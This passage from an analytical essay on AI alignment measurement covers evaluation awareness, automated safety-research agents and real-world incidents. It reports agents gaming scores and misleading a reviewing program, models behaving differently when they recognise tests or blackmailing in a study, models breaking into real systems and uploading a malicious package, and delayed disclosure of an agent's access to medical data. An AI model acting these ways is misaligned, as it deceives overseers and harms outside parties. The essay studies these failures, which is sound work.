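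Here a is the share of tests the model recognises, r is how often it misbehaves when it recognises one, and u is how often it misbehaves when it does not. Using Anthropic's figures for r and u, a model that recognised 20% of its tests would have a measured rate of 45%. If a later version recognised 80% of them, the rate would fall to 16%. The company could report a large improvement even though the model was just as likely as before to blackmail someone when it thought the situation was real.

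Measurements of a model's awareness that it is being tested vary with the method. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. But models do not necessarily consider the question unless asked. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion of being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from its automated audits. That figure probably understates the model's awareness, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

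Correlation alone does not show that recognising a test makes a model behave better, because the tests that models recognise may be clumsy ones in which behaving well is easy anyway. To test for a causal effect, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to use to recognise tests, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. This is better evidence of causation, though intervening inside a model can also disturb other things.

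The effect is not universal either. Jackson notes that GPT-6 Astra often seemed aware that the British institute's tests were simulations but attacked anyway, including targets it had called real. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI advises readers to weigh the absence of observed failures together with findings on test recognition and the limits of monitoring. The company also records when a model reasons about how it will be graded.

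So models sometimes recognise tests, and at least some behave differently when they do. We can still only infer how much bad behaviour current scores miss in ordinary use, because measuring it would require knowing u for real work. Companies can get a better estimate by watching models do real work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) opens by saying that "we cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it". The approach it describes combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, and with audits in which people or programs try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring is less artificial than a test, but it may detect a serious failure only after it has begun.

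### Automating the problems that have scores

AI agents can now do some safety research themselves, provided that a computer can score the results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the job of reducing ten failures in small open models:

- **Truthfulness:** deception, hallucination, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and concealing uncertainty
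- **Resistance to misuse:** jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document
- **Treatment of people:** social bias and violations of privacy
- **Pursuit of goals:** power seeking and reward hacking

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. It then read the other agents' results and tried again. The score came from three to five benchmarks, and for each one it used the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

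share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

If a model's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, the method has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which discourages them from neglecting any benchmark. A method that closed 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 2% on another would score √(0.5 × 0.02), or 0.1, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.26. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero.

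For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the result on a benchmark that the agents never saw. In audits of simulated conversations, the selected methods reduced nearly every failure, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not generalise. This somewhat supports Campbell's proposal to use several imperfect indicators instead of one.

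Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas and received 30, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching, but the agents and the researchers worked under very different conditions.

| | Human researchers | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | up to eight hours per idea | up to 48 hours per failure |
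| Methods tried | 30 in total, over seven failures | roughly 150 per failure |
| Chance to improve a method after seeing its score | no | yes |
| Cost | $150 an hour | about $4 an hour for each agent |

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas and the best of 150 noisy scores will be too high on average. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero once the researchers excluded methods that damaged the model's general abilities. But five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the computers that trained the models, while a single idea could cost $1,200 in human time.

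The researchers also flagged cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. None of the winning methods relied on cheating, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that pursued high scores harder might hide its cheating better.

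They chose these ten failures partly because benchmarks for them already existed. They say the results may not extend to open-ended research, where people have trouble judging whether an answer is right. An agent also has no score to improve if a failure is too new or rare for anyone to have built a test. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked for several days, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

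The study therefore shows that automation can make progress on scored problems quickly and cheaply. It does not show that the field will neglect the others, but incentives give strong reason to infer this, since a laboratory can buy visible progress on sycophancy for a thousand dollars but not on Wentworth's harder problems. The experiment also showed some sign of narrowing. Of the agents' proposals on sycophancy, 98% shared one basic approach, as did 95% of those on power seeking.

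Agents could instead give people more time for problems without benchmarks by taking over the problems that have them. This would resemble Holmstrom and Milgrom's recommendation to separate easily measured work from other work. Chen and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine those methods. Whether this frees anyone for open-ended research depends on what employers and funders do with the savings.

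### Harm outside the model

Between late July and early September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where other programmers could have downloaded it.

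In a test of this kind, a model is supposed to attack, and breaking in counts as success. Everyone else's safety depends almost entirely on whether the attack can reach a real computer. No score for the model can measure that, because it depends on how people set up the network and whether anyone checks it. The incidents are direct evidence for Dobbe and Kroll's argument from system safety that an arrangement of people and machines can cause harm even when each part seems to do its job.

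In its own assessment, Anthropic also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. A model that stopped to ask about the evidence might have prevented the harm despite the faulty network, and developers could reasonably test whether models do this. The incidents also complicate the problem of test recognition, because Claude behaved better in the blackmail study when it believed it was being tested, while here the same belief gave it a reason to keep attacking.

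How the organisation responds when something goes wrong also matters. Jackson writes that OpenAI's agents gained access to Australian government medical data, and that the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks. Faster disclosure would have let the government respond sooner, but it would not have changed the model's score.

The incidents show that testing can itself cause harm, but not that a preoccupation with scores caused the misconfigurations, since engineers also make such mistakes in organisations with no interest in benchmarks. Developers have also started to look beyond the model itself. OpenAI says it isolated GPT-6 Astra more strictly during development, encrypted saved copies of it and monitored everything it did, including its written reasoning. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day of the GPT-6.1 cancellation, says that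 companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any leading-edge reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI's early guidelines for these cases cover operating practices and incident investigation as well as technical safeguards.

### Slow harm across institutions

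*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that companies and governments may stop serving people once they no longer need them. It applies the same argument to culture, because a culture has so far needed people to pass it on. Each institution could drift away from human interests even while every AI in it did what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues expected the changes to reinforce one another. A company that earns its money with very few employees can spend some of it lobbying for laws that favor such companies. A government that taxes AI production needs its citizens' cooperation less, much as some governments that live on oil revenue pay little attention to their voters. People might object at each stage, but those who refused to use AI would fall behind competitors who used it.

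To detect this, Kulveit and colleagues suggested indicators for the economy, culture and government. Statisticians could record AI's share of output separately from that of human labour and other capital, and track how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI. They could also look at how much of what people read and watch comes from AI, and at people's relationships with AI companions. For governments, they could track the use of AI in courts, policy and security, and whether laws have become too complex for people to understand.

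None of these is an agreed measure of disempowerment, and most depend on hard judgements. If an AI recommends a merger and the directors approve it in five minutes, it is unclear who made the decision. Shares are easier to calculate but can mislead. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers receive 60. If AI raises output to 1,000 and workers receive 100, their share has fallen from 60% to 10%, but they can buy two-thirds more. An optimist would focus on that gain, but Kulveit and colleagues would worry about the falling share, because workers who produce so little of the total have less bargaining power, and whoever controls the rest can outbid them for land and energy.

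Critics of the argument reply that an AI that really served its users would warn them about the drift and help them resist it. This might work for a single person, but competing companies could each receive honest advice and still find it too costly to hold back alone. A second objection is that people can keep power without doing useful work. Pensioners receive money from the state because they vote and the law protects them, and Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and pensioners live in countries that still need other people's labour. These examples suggest that people could avoid disempowerment, but they don't show that people will.

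This consequence rests more on inference than the other five. There is good evidence that AI now does some work people used to do, but not that institutions have become less responsive as a result. Nobody had an agreed measure of such harms before safety benchmarks existed, and economists and political scientists study many of the same questions under other names, so it would also be wrong to conclude that the benchmarks caused the neglect of these harms.

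In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) doubts that a better score is the right response. LaCroix applies to AI the economic idea of a principal who delegates work to an agent. Alignment can fail because the system has the wrong objective, because people cannot see what it is doing, or because it serves some people at the expense of others. Predictive policing can involve all three failures. Arrest records are a biased proxy for crime, and the people the police stop can't inspect the program and have the least power to correct it. LaCroix asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs, and wants institutions through which the people affected can contest the answers.

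For this reason, one number could not settle the matter, but a public body that hears complaints would still need evidence about whether people were losing influence. The proposed indicators could provide some of it, as long as nobody turned them into targets. A government that had to raise the human share of output could order companies to hire people for jobs that an AI was already doing. The figure would improve, but companies that did not need their employees would still have little reason to listen to them.
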